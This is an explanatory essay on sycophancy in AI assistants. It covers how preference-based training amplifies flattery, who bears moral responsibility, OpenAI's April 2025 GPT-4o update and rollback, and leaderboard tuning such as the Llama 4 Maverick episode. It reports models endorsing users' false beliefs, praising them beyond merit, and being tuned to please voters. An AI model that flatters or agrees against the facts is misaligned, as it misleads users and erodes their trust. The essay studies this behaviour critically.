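# Who Is Responsible When Crowd Approval Trains AI Models to Flatter

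## How many people's approval becomes a model's habit, and what responsibility means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often agree with users, praise their work and endorse their feelings more than the facts or good judgment support. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and most of it is what people ordinarily call flattery. A common explanation is the way companies train the assistants. A company collects a very large number of judgments about which answers people like, then adjusts its model to produce more answers of that kind. Each person who supplies a judgment reads two answers and clicks on the one she likes better, or gives a thumbs up to a reply that pleased her. The trained model may flatter everybody even if none of these people wanted an assistant that does.

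The people who click, the laboratories that train on the clicks, and the operators of public leaderboards that rank models by popular vote could each be blamed for models' flattery or expected to correct it. Who is responsible depends partly on how the training works and partly on what "responsible" means, since the word covers several quite different claims.

### What counts as sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the term most narrowly, counting a response as sycophantic when it endorses a false belief that the user's message conveys. The user may state the belief outright ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or imply it, as when someone asks why the so-called experts lie about the climate. Under this definition, a factual error that the user's message didn't prompt is not sycophancy.

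That usage suits a mathematical treatment, but it leaves out much of what people complain about. In the broader sense, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what truth or good judgment supports. These are different behaviours, and a model can show one without the others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for its view. The model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, which both pays an undeserved compliment and endorses a falsehood. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that they would not mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

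The researchers then looked inside several open models for the patterns of internal activity that went with false agreement and with praise. Adding the pattern for false agreement made a model endorse more false claims but hardly changed how often it praised. Adding the pattern for praise made it praise more, with little effect on false agreement. Much of this work used short arithmetic and factual questions with praise written in by the researchers, though the separation also held in longer and freer conversations. If the separation holds generally, a laboratory that stops its model from agreeing with false claims will not, by doing so, stop it from praising too much.

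Praise is harder to judge than agreement because there is no correct answer to compare it with. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) counts only praise beyond what the occasion warrants, and it treats more praise as warranted the further a contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user. "Great job" is fair to a five-year-old who has done a sum but slightly excessive for an engineer who has done the same. By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 15.1% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 12.0% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates for two Chinese models, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were 29.0% and 32.3%. Rates also varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry and 41.9% of those on moral reasoning.

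The standard for excessive praise is itself open to dispute. The researchers asked two schoolteachers, each with decades in the classroom, to mark excessive praise independently. The teachers agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the researchers was lower, at 0.45 on average. Even experienced teachers can disagree about which praise is excessive, which affects how far anyone can blame a rater who fails to notice it in a model's response.

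Validation means endorsing a person's feelings or self-image without judging her work. "I understand why you feel that way" is validation, and it is often the right thing to say. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of herself; the model's answer shifts towards it; and the shift displaces independent judgment. Warmth, politeness and honest agreement do not qualify on their own. OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. According to a passage quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the assistant should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

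### From a click to a habit

A laboratory starts with a base model, which has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and first trains it to imitate good answers. It then uses preference data, which record which of two or more answers people preferred, or whether they approved of a single answer. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks one, while a thumbs up or down rates a single answer. Thumbs ratings from ordinary use of the product, along with side-by-side choices and return visits, can be called user signals.

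No laboratory could ask people about every answer its model might give. It therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer, and uses the prediction as a score. For pairwise comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a reward, r, and makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

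P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training the reward model means finding rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the laboratory adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It usually also penalises the assistant for straying too far from its starting behaviour. Shapira and colleagues write the goal as the average reward minus 1/β times the distance between the new and the old distribution of answers, where β stands for optimisation pressure. A large β makes straying cheap, so training pushes the assistant harder towards whatever scores well. In the ideal case the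 outcome has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing a flattering update to GPT-4o that April, describes how the company trains and tests its models. OpenAI trains a model on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The candidate model then goes through automated tests, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks. Finally, a small number of users try it, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their patterns of use. If OpenAI releases the model, many more people give feedback on its answers, and that feedback can be used in the next round of training. User approval may therefore both shape the model and help decide whether it is ready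 for release. A test that relies on user approval will not flag a bias towards agreeable answers that the model learned from the same signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how training can amplify a slight preference among raters. A user makes a mistake, and the model can agree with her or correct her. The base model agrees half the time. Raters see both answers and prefer the agreeing one in 55% of comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training at pressure β then multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^β.

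| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreement, if the base model agreed 50% of the time | Agreement, if the base model agreed 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 55% | 6% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 7.44 | 88% | 28% |

At a pressure of 1, the model that started at 50% agrees exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. At higher pressures it agrees more often than that, with no new votes. The result depends on both the raters' preference and the pressure the laboratory applied. If the raters had split evenly, the gap would have been zero and no amount of pressure would have moved the model. If 55% of them had preferred the correction, a pressure of 10 would have cut agreement from 50% to 12%.

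The 55% figure also doesn't show how preferences were divided among the raters. It would be the same if every rater leaned slightly towards agreement, or if 55 raters in a hundred always chose agreement and the other 45 always chose the correction. In the second case, nearly half the raters would have voted every time against the habit the model acquired. Each vote also has little effect on its own. With 10,000 comparisons, switching one vote from agreement to correction lowers the final rate at a pressure of 10 by about 0.04 percentage points.

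The example is simplified in that it gives every agreeing answer the same reward and assumes training reaches the ideal solution, which actual methods only approximate. A pressure of 10 also has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling all rewards and halving β leaves the result unchanged. Laboratories also mix in signals that favour correct answers, which can cancel a lean of this size. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the mechanism, but whether real raters lean this way is an empirical question.

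### The people and organisations involved

The clicks come from paid annotators, volunteer voters and ordinary users. Annotators compare answers under instructions written by a laboratory or its contractor. Volunteers vote on a preference leaderboard, a public site that shows them pairs of answers and turns their votes into a ranking of models. (The Bradley-Terry formula can produce this ranking too, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer.) Ordinary users mostly aren't trying to judge answers. They want help with a letter or advice about a rash, and they click thumbs up or down in passing, or simply come back the next day. All these people are raters in the sense that their judgment enters preference data, but only the annotators have taken on rating as a job, and users may not know that their clicks can be used in training.

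Laboratories decide which signals to collect, how to weigh them, how hard to optimise for them and whether to release the resulting model. Leaderboard operators decide how to present the choice to voters and how to count the votes. Operators can influence models without training any themselves, because if a high ranking brings customers or investment, laboratories have a reason to build what voters like.

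### What "responsible" can mean

Someone who says that raters are responsible for a model's flattery may mean only that their clicks helped cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates this causal claim from a moral one with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. She caused the explosion, but she may well not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it.

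Philosophers usually recognise two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over what she did, and it must be fair, given her state of knowledge, to hold her to account for the act and its consequences. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) points out that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can therefore be responsible for a blunder by her subordinates that she did not foresee, if she should have known that blunders of that kind were likely. Thompson is also reluctant to accept the excuse "I had no choice", which in organisations generally means that the speaker did not choose the range of options. A paid annotator who is instructed to reward a friendly tone is in that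 position. She can be held responsible for what she did within the instructions, but hardly for the instructions themselves.

Blame is also only one way of holding people responsible for the past. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) imagine a man with a seizure disorder who involuntarily slaps the person he is talking to. He is accountable to her, meaning that she may fairly demand an explanation, because she has reason to suspect that he was in control of himself. The seizure explains the slap and clears him of blame. If he has hurt her badly, he should still help her and call a doctor. This duty to make good the harm is moral liability. Here it seems to rest on his having caused the injury, although some philosophers hold that only people who are to blame can be liable.

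A duty to correct or prevent something concerns the future. Van de Poel and Sand follow the philosopher Robert Goodin in treating it as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. Whoever has this duty must satisfy herself that some process will bring the result about, check on the process from time to time, and step in when it falters. She needs some power over what happens next, but she need not be to blame for the problem. So a laboratory could have a duty to correct a model's flattery even if it had no way of foreseeing it.

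Being able to fix flattery most easily is a strong reason for having the duty to fix it, but it does not quite settle who has that duty. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, presents an inference from being best placed to carry out a duty to having it. A critic writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected to the inference in that form, because the best-placed agent may have to give up doing something still more valuable.

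Legal liability is another, separate kind of responsibility. It depends on statutes and precedents, and a court can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without finding that anybody in the firm behaved badly. The law also has to divide compensation among those who are liable. Thompson (2004) remarks in *The Problem of Many Hands* that we can call one official more morally responsible than another without implying that their degrees of fault correspond to shares of compensation.

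### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses are to hold responsible either whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole, and Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He argued again in 2017 that holding only the organisation responsible leaves its members all equally guilty or all equally excused, whatever each of them did. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

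That procedure has to address the familiar defence a laboratory might offer, that a competitor would have released an agreeable model if it had not. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He rejects it because if it excuses one party, it excuses each of the others in turn, leaving nobody who could have been the alternative. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it.

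Van de Poel and Sand discuss a related case where three people, unaware of one another, each pour some of a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. Given what the other two did, no one person's pouring made any difference, yet it seems wrong to let all three off. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that it may be enough if the act would make a difference in at least one possible combination of what the others do, though they concede that this test may be too weak. Unlike the lake case, the invented example of the raters has no threshold, and every vote shifts the final rate a little. A rater therefore can't say that her click made no difference, only that the difference was minute and that she had no means of seeing it.

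Thompson concedes that an organisation can do more harm than its members' individual faults account for. In such cases he looks to the people who designed the process, and to those who had the knowledge and power to redesign it once its effects were visible but did not. He would also appoint specific people to oversee the process from then on, so that it is clear who is to blame if it causes harm again.

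Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define "many hands" more strictly. In their definition, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem arises when a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but no individual can. For Thompson, the difficulty is largely that the responsible people are hard to find among many contributors. Better records would often ease it, though he thought it was partly a difficulty of principle. Under the later definition, complete records might only confirm that no individual can reasonably be held responsible. Their book has a version of the problem for each sense of responsibility, so a particular person may have a clear duty to correct an outcome even when no individual is to blame for it.

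Whether flattery fits this definition depends on which group counts as the collective. A laboratory is at least a plausible candidate because it has managers, procedures and aims. Raters are scattered, mostly unknown to each other, and not trying to achieve anything together. The nearest category in the book is the "occasional collection", meaning people without a common aim who can still reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid a harm. Bystanders who could lift a car off an injured cyclist would seem to qualify, but it is much less obvious that hundreds of millions of people giving a chatbot a thumbs up or down do.

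## The view that the laboratories are to blame

People who blame the laboratories argue that laboratories decide what enters training, how much each signal counts and whether to release the result. Raters make none of these decisions, and a laboratory can test the finished model before anyone outside does.

A laboratory's choice of weights can by itself determine whether a model mostly corrects its users or mostly agrees with them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory uses two reward signals when a user makes a mistake. Its main signal scores correcting the mistake 0.3 higher than agreeing with it, while its users' ratings score agreeing 0.5 higher. If the laboratory gives the main signal nine-tenths of the weight, correction comes out ahead by 0.22 (0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5), and training at a pressure of 10 lowers the model's rate of agreement from 50% to 10%. If the laboratory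 splits the weight evenly, agreement comes out ahead by 0.10, and the same training raises the rate from 50% to 73%. The users' ratings are part of the cause, since they favour agreement in both cases, but the difference between the two results comes entirely from the laboratory's choice of weights.

### Whether a company can be to blame

Someone might still doubt that a company, as opposed to the people who work there, can be to blame for anything. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that when we describe a group's beliefs or attitudes, we are only describing its members indirectly. For example, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that most industrial workers are determined to resist it. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) thinks Quinton may be right about the working class but wrong about companies, courts and states, because they are organised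 in a way that a social class is not.

List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals based on what it represents. He allows that even a thermostat can meet this definition. To hold an agent responsible, List also requires that it can make moral judgments about its choices and follow them, has the relevant information or reasonable access to it, and has enough freedom and control to choose. He developed these requirements from conditions in his 2011 book with the philosopher Philip Pettit.

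A laboratory plausibly meets these conditions. It learns about its model through tests and usage figures, it has targets, and it acts on both when it trains and releases models. OpenAI, for example, has a written standard in its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. The company can check whether a model meets that standard and hold it back if it doesn't. Raters as a group can do none of this. They resemble the pedestrians in one of List's examples, who cause a stampede in a town centre when foot traffic combines in an unforeseeable way. The pedestrians have no way of forming a judgment together, and List thinks they are too amorphous a group to plausibly bear responsibility. Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, also argues that corporations are fit to bear responsibility for what they do, because they are "conversable" agents, roughly ones that others can reason with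 and hold to their word.

List illustrates the problem with blaming only individuals through a case borrowed from Pettit, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy at every level. Yet nobody was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster, and because the law focused on individual liability, the sloppiness of the organisation as a whole counted for little.

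List rejects the inference that the company must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be. There may be nobody to blame for some harms, as with the stampede. So even if the raters are innocent, anyone who blames the laboratories still has to show that a laboratory meets the conditions for responsibility, which seems likely, and that it did something wrong.

### Control that continues after release

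Part of a laboratory's fault may lie in how it treats a model that people are already using. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games and ask who is responsible when a fictional character leads someone to harm. They argue that people who befriend a chatbot often know it isn't a person and play along, much as readers do with a novel, but that it can still move them. The title refers to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. After the novel came out in 1774, reports spread that more young men were killing themselves. But Goethe could not alter the copies people already had or control how they read them.

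Game developers keep more control. Riot Games, for example, tracks how people behave in *League of Legends* and uses automated systems to intervene against abuse. Chatbot companies have less control over content than either, because each user steers her own conversation, but Voinea and colleagues conclude that they bear more responsibility. Their argument rests on a duty of care, which requires an agent to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. A company need only be able to foresee the kind of harm and do something about it, even if it cannot foresee which user will be harmed or what the chatbot will say to her. Companies can detect patterns across many conversations and change a chatbot at any time. The company behind the companion app Replika, for example, cut back its chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play after finding that they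 were sexually harassing users.

Voinea and colleagues add that the design of chatbots makes it harder for a user to keep in mind that she is not talking to someone who cares about her. Chatbots appear in windows like those people use to text their friends, and they remember past conversations, simulate empathy and flatter. A company that has made her less wary in this way can't blame the result on her credulity alone.

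The paper is mainly about grave harms such as suicide and violence, which most flattery doesn't cause. A duty of care covers smaller harms too, though it presumably requires laboratories to do less to prevent them. Flattery is also harder to monitor. Software can search conversations for mentions of self-harm, with some errors, but even experienced teachers agree only moderately about which praise is excessive. However, a laboratory can test whether its model endorses falsehoods without reading anyone's conversations, by putting mistaken claims to the model before release and counting how often it agrees.

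A company might also be able to monitor for a harm and not do so. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report for The New York Times that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. On the view that Voinea and colleagues defend, this counts against the company, because it could have looked for those signs and a prudent company would have had reason to.

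### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented test of the argument. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Users' preferences already played a large part in its training. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in February 2026, people involved in the training said researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices. The same people said colleagues credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users.

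Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson defended paying attention to it, saying that people return to something useful. But people may also return to something that flatters them, and a count of returns doesn't distinguish between the two. An early sign of trouble had come in March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked some of his deputies to look into it.

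The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But in what it called an early assessment, the company said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The Times reported more bluntly that the teams that examined the model afterwards found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

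OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests the company used to clear a model for release measured it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

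The last check before launch was a "vibe check", OpenAI's term for having staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, ran the check on HH. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

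OpenAI gives a milder account. It says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and that some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. Both accounts could be true if the complaints on Slack never reached the final review in those terms. But the decision to launch deserves more blame if the company overrode a specific complaint that turned out to be correct, as the employees describe, than if it overrode a vague unease, as OpenAI describes.

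OpenAI says that it had to choose between the testers' subjective judgment and the favourable numbers, and that it launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

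OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two posts, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, dated 2 May, said that launching was the wrong call. It described user feedback as critical to the company's decisions but added that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Companies sometimes accept responsibility because it is good public relations, so this sentence doesn't settle who is morally to blame. OpenAI gave stronger evidence in the same post when it acknowledged that it had a warning and could have waited, but chose to launch.

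The rollback may be harder to excuse than the launch. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, and described it as more balanced. Compared with HH, it probably was. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. The Journal also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI went back to GG to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It could defend this as a reasonable trade, since a still older model would have been worse at things people need, but not as an accident, because its chief executive had already described the fault in public.

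### Harmless parts, and the people who put them together

OpenAI says that each change looked beneficial on its own and that the changes may have made the model sycophantic only in combination. If so, perhaps everyone who contributed behaved reasonably, since neither the engineer who added fresher data nor the one who improved the memory had reason to expect the model to start flattering users.

This defence works well for those engineers but poorly for the company, which tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single model for evaluation. Any organisation that divides work this way is responsible for checking the whole. OpenAI had a team doing so, and it reported that something was wrong with the combined model. The defence does bear on how serious the fault was. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) described the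 change as apparently unintentional, and nothing in the later accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the April model to flatter people. The charge that fits the evidence is negligence, together with too much faith in numbers based on users' approval.

It is harder to say who inside the company was negligent. OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout, and ISPR's *Perils of presence* notes that the company did not credit the second one to a particular author. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify Turley as the person overseeing the update, but they don't say who made the final decision. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, answered questions from the public on Reddit and said that the company had not been nuanced enough in how it used feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. Her team had raised the concern, so the fact that she helped explain the failure doesn't show that she was most to blame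 for it.

The engineers who made individual changes are nearly blameless under Thompson's test of contribution, knowledge and compulsion. The Model Behavior team knew the most and raised its concerns. It apparently could not stop a launch, since OpenAI committed only afterwards to letting concerns about behaviour block one. At most, its members could be blamed for not pressing harder. Whoever approved the release is most likely to deserve individual blame, because that person or group had the test results and at least some version of the team's concern, and could have waited.

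Some of the fault predates April. Turley told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage should matter. Two years later the company could measure whether an update brought people back the next day, but it had no release test for whether the update flattered them. Senior managers presumably shaped those priorities over time, perhaps without any one of them deciding to leave sycophancy out.

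This part of the story is most like the ferry company's, because a bad process built up through many people's choices and omissions. The launch decision is not much like it, because somebody weighed a warning against the figures and went with the figures. List's argument lets us blame the laboratory as well as that person.

### Whether users got what they chose

A more generous reading of OpenAI's decision is that the people who tried HH liked it, and it would have been paternalistic to withhold something adults liked because the company thought it knew better. OpenAI's staff had a similar argument in 2020, when Replika was using the company's technology to provide artificial companions. Some employees thought this was too risky to allow, and others replied that adults should be able to do as they wanted.

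Later events give this reading some support. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. A strong backlash led the company to quickly restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When it announced that it would retire the model for good on 13 February 2026, more than 20,000 people signed petitions, several of which opposed the decision. One user, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents.

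But the users in the April trial only preferred certain answers and came back more often, which falls short of fully choosing a flattering assistant. OpenAI inferred from this that they wanted the model, and nobody appears to have asked them whether they wanted unearned praise. A person who likes being told that her business plan is brilliant may still want to know if it isn't, and she will have trouble noticing undeserved praise because it looks to her much like the deserved kind. The public's complaints that weekend suggest that many people objected once they recognised the flattery, but they don't show that most users did, since people who enjoyed HH had less reason to post about it.

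Users also had little information about the update. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes included too little information about what had changed. In his post, Altman described an improved personality. Because HH was the default, most people who got it had not chosen it.

The argument from adult choice is much stronger for people who were still using GPT-4o in early 2026. They paid at least $20 a month and had to pick the model from a submenu for each new chat, after months of news reports about its faults. OpenAI put them at 0.1% of ChatGPT users on any given day, which could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. They had a fair idea of what they were getting, and they are plausibly responsible for some of its effect on them. Voinea and colleagues would make exceptions for children,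 teenagers and others who find it harder to keep in mind that the chatbot's character is fictional.

Even here, only the company could decide whether to keep offering GPT-4o. Altman said in October 2025 that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm they didn't want. A user who accepts the risk to herself can't accept it for a more vulnerable stranger. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Voinea and colleagues treat withdrawal as the outer limit of reasonable care, and as the responsible course when grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them and the benefits don't justify the remaining risk. The lawyers now suing OpenAI say it should have acted sooner.

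### Whether competition left a choice

A laboratory can also say that its rivals forced it to build a flattering model. If people prefer an agreeable assistant, a company that refuses to build one will lose users to a company that does, and there will be just as much flattery.

OpenAI was under real pressure. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. On Monday 1 December Altman went further and declared a "code red". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the code red memo called for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman told staff it was a critical time for ChatGPT and that OpenAI would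 delay other projects, including its advertising plans.

Both alarms came months after the April launch, so they can't excuse it. Competition was already strong in the spring, but waiting would hardly have ruined OpenAI. It could have kept the existing version for a few more weeks while it looked into what the testers had noticed, and the rollback showed that it could get by without the update. The December memo also suggests that OpenAI had some freedom to delay an update, since it was able to put off its advertising plans to improve its main product.

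List's condition of free choice is useful here because pressure comes in degrees. Rivals made restraint harder for OpenAI, and some of that difficulty was real, since people did complain that GPT-5 was colder. Enough pressure might excuse a small laboratory that would go under if it held out alone, but it is difficult to see how it could excuse one with 800 million weekly users. Thompson rejects the excuse from alternative cause, which in this case is that someone else would have built the flattering model anyway. Voinea and colleagues argue that if a product is profitable only because its design predictably blurs users' sense of what is real, its maker can't dismiss the resulting harm as user error or bad luck.

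Competition explains why a laboratory might repeat the mistake. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* cites the Journal's reporting that the code red memo called for "better use of user signals". Tangermann takes this to mean relying more on feedback to boost engagement, even if this increased sycophancy. But the phrase could also cover more careful filtering of the same signals, and after the April update OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. So the memo is weak evidence that the company had decided to flatter people. Still, OpenAI had written in May that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. If its models became more flattering after December because it relied more on that feedback, it could not claim to be surprised.

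Altman also wrote in the memo that OpenAI should be at the top of "things like" LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by public vote. A laboratory with that aim has a reason to please the leaderboard's voters as well as its own users.

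## The view that leaderboards share the blame

The leaderboard that Altman named in his memo started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders launched it in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later renamed it LMArena, and now call it Arena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons of models' answers by June 2026.

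Arena doesn't train the models it ranks. On this view, it still shares responsibility for the results because it runs a contest that a model can win by pleasing strangers, and anyone could have expected laboratories to train their models for it.

### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets two answers, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation with both before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena chooses which two models she sees and reveals their names only after she has voted. She therefore can't favour a model for its reputation, and a laboratory can't match its model only against weak opponents.

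Arena turns the votes into scores with the same Bradley-Terry formula that laboratories use for reward models. A win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, and Arena can use shared opponents to rank two models that voters have never compared directly. The scores use the same scale as chess ratings. Leaving ties aside, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points just over 51%.

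A model's score rises by the same amount whether people vote for its answer because it is more accurate or because it is friendlier. The founders had some evidence that this didn't matter much. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But voters' task has become harder since then. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes asking Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and getting two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points. He didn't know which was better, and he argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that people in this position tend to go by style, which benefits long, chatty and friendly answers.

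### What a contest rewards

Suppose a newspaper editor pays a bonus to whichever reporter gets the most clicks, and the headlines become misleading. Each reporter is to blame for her own headlines. But the editor chose to reward clicks, could easily have guessed what reporters would do to get them, and can change the bonus at any time. He can share the blame without reducing theirs, because blame isn't a fixed amount they have to split.

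The editor's problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before any laboratory trains for votes, a model that wins many of them is probably good, since the work that makes a model more accurate also tends to make people like it better. Once a laboratory trains for votes, it can win them by any method that works, and making the tone warmer may be easier than reducing mistakes. The score still rises, but it becomes a weaker measure of accuracy.

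LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, said it shared only 20% of its vote data because of the risk of overfitting, meaning that laboratories would tailor their models to the test. The operators therefore knew about the general problem, but it is less clear that they could have foreseen flattery in particular, as opposed to, say, models trained on the most popular questions.

### The Llama 4 Maverick affair

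In early April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Testers then noticed that the version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* recounts. The leaderboard version was chattier. Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and other data to laboratories, reports that when someone asked it "what time is it?", it responded with bold text, emojis and several bulleted options, but never answered the question.

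On 8 April the operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the votes with the prompts and answers, promised to update their rules, and added the public version of Maverick to the site, where it ranked 32nd. Older models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked higher, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

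A difference of thirty places suggests that tuning a model to please Arena's voters could greatly improve its rank. Length and layout probably don't explain the whole difference, since The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell only to fifth place after an adjustment for them. But the reports describe a wordy, cheerful model that used many emojis, not one that agreed with its users' mistakes or overpraised their work. The affair is good evidence that Arena's voters rewarded an ingratiating manner, but weaker evidence that they rewarded flattery.

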